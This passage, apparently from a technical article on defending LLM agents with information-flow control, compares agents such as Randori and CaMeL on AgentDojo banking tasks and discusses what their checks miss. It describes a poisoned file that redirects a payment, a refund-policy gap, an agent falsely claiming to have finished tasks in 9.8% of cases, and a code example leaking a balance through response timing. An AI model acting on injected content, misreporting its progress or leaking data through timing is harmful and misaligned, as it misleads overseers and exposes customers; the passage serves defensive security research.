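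The researchers built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It writes a plan and practises it on an artificial bank until it works, then runs it on the real one. Retrying is safe during practice because the artificial bank contains no untrusted data. They also reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. These are the tasks completed without attacks, out of 48 attempts:

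| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 26 |
| CaMeL, policy off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy on | 18 | 18 |

Endorsement appears to recover much of the work that strict policies prevent, but the amount lost varies. CaMeL completed 75.3% of AgentDojo's tasks when Liao and colleagues ran it on the full set with a different model.

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. But the benchmark does little to test the labels. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the plan never includes the tool the attacker needs. In the rest, CaMeL with its policy off still resisted 138 of 141 attacks with MiMo-v2.5 and all 141 with GPT-5.2. The scores are therefore better evidence for the value of planning before reading untrusted data than for the value of information-flow control, and the main evidence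 for LLMbda is its proofs.

### Errors that pass every check

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, much like TraceGrant's poisoned bill. The agent did what the user asked, and its limits permitted the payment. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers found the same kind of case and excluded it from what their system defends against.

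The shop can make a similar mistake in its own policies. Its rules require someone to confirm each refund, but they don't require that person to be the one who placed the order. An agent that refunds a stranger's order to whoever asks would obey the rules. No soundness theorem can reveal this mistake, because the theorem takes the policy as given. The shop can look for such gaps by having people review actions the policy allowed in past runs, and by asking someone who did not write the policy to list what it should forbid.

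A false answer can also pass the checks. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that the guarantee covers water damage, the reply still has the type `Text` and contains no secrets. The host can check what an agent claims about its own actions. In one test, TraceGrant's agent claimed to have finished before it had in 9.8% of cases, and the host could reject those claims because it had its own record of the completed steps. The host has no such record of what the guarantee covers, so the shop would have to compare the reply with the guarantee.

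Finally, an agent can pass on information through something that carries no label, such as time:

```
let u = if balance > 1000 then longCalculation() else () in
email(asker, "Thank you for your message.")
```

The calculation's result has the label `S`, but the program never uses that result. The email has the same text and recipient whatever the balance is, so the check on `email` allows it. A customer who measures how long the reply takes can still learn whether the balance is over $1,000. LLMbda's theorem does not rule this out, because the language does not model time. The shop could send all its replies on the hour, which would hide most such delays but make every customer wait.
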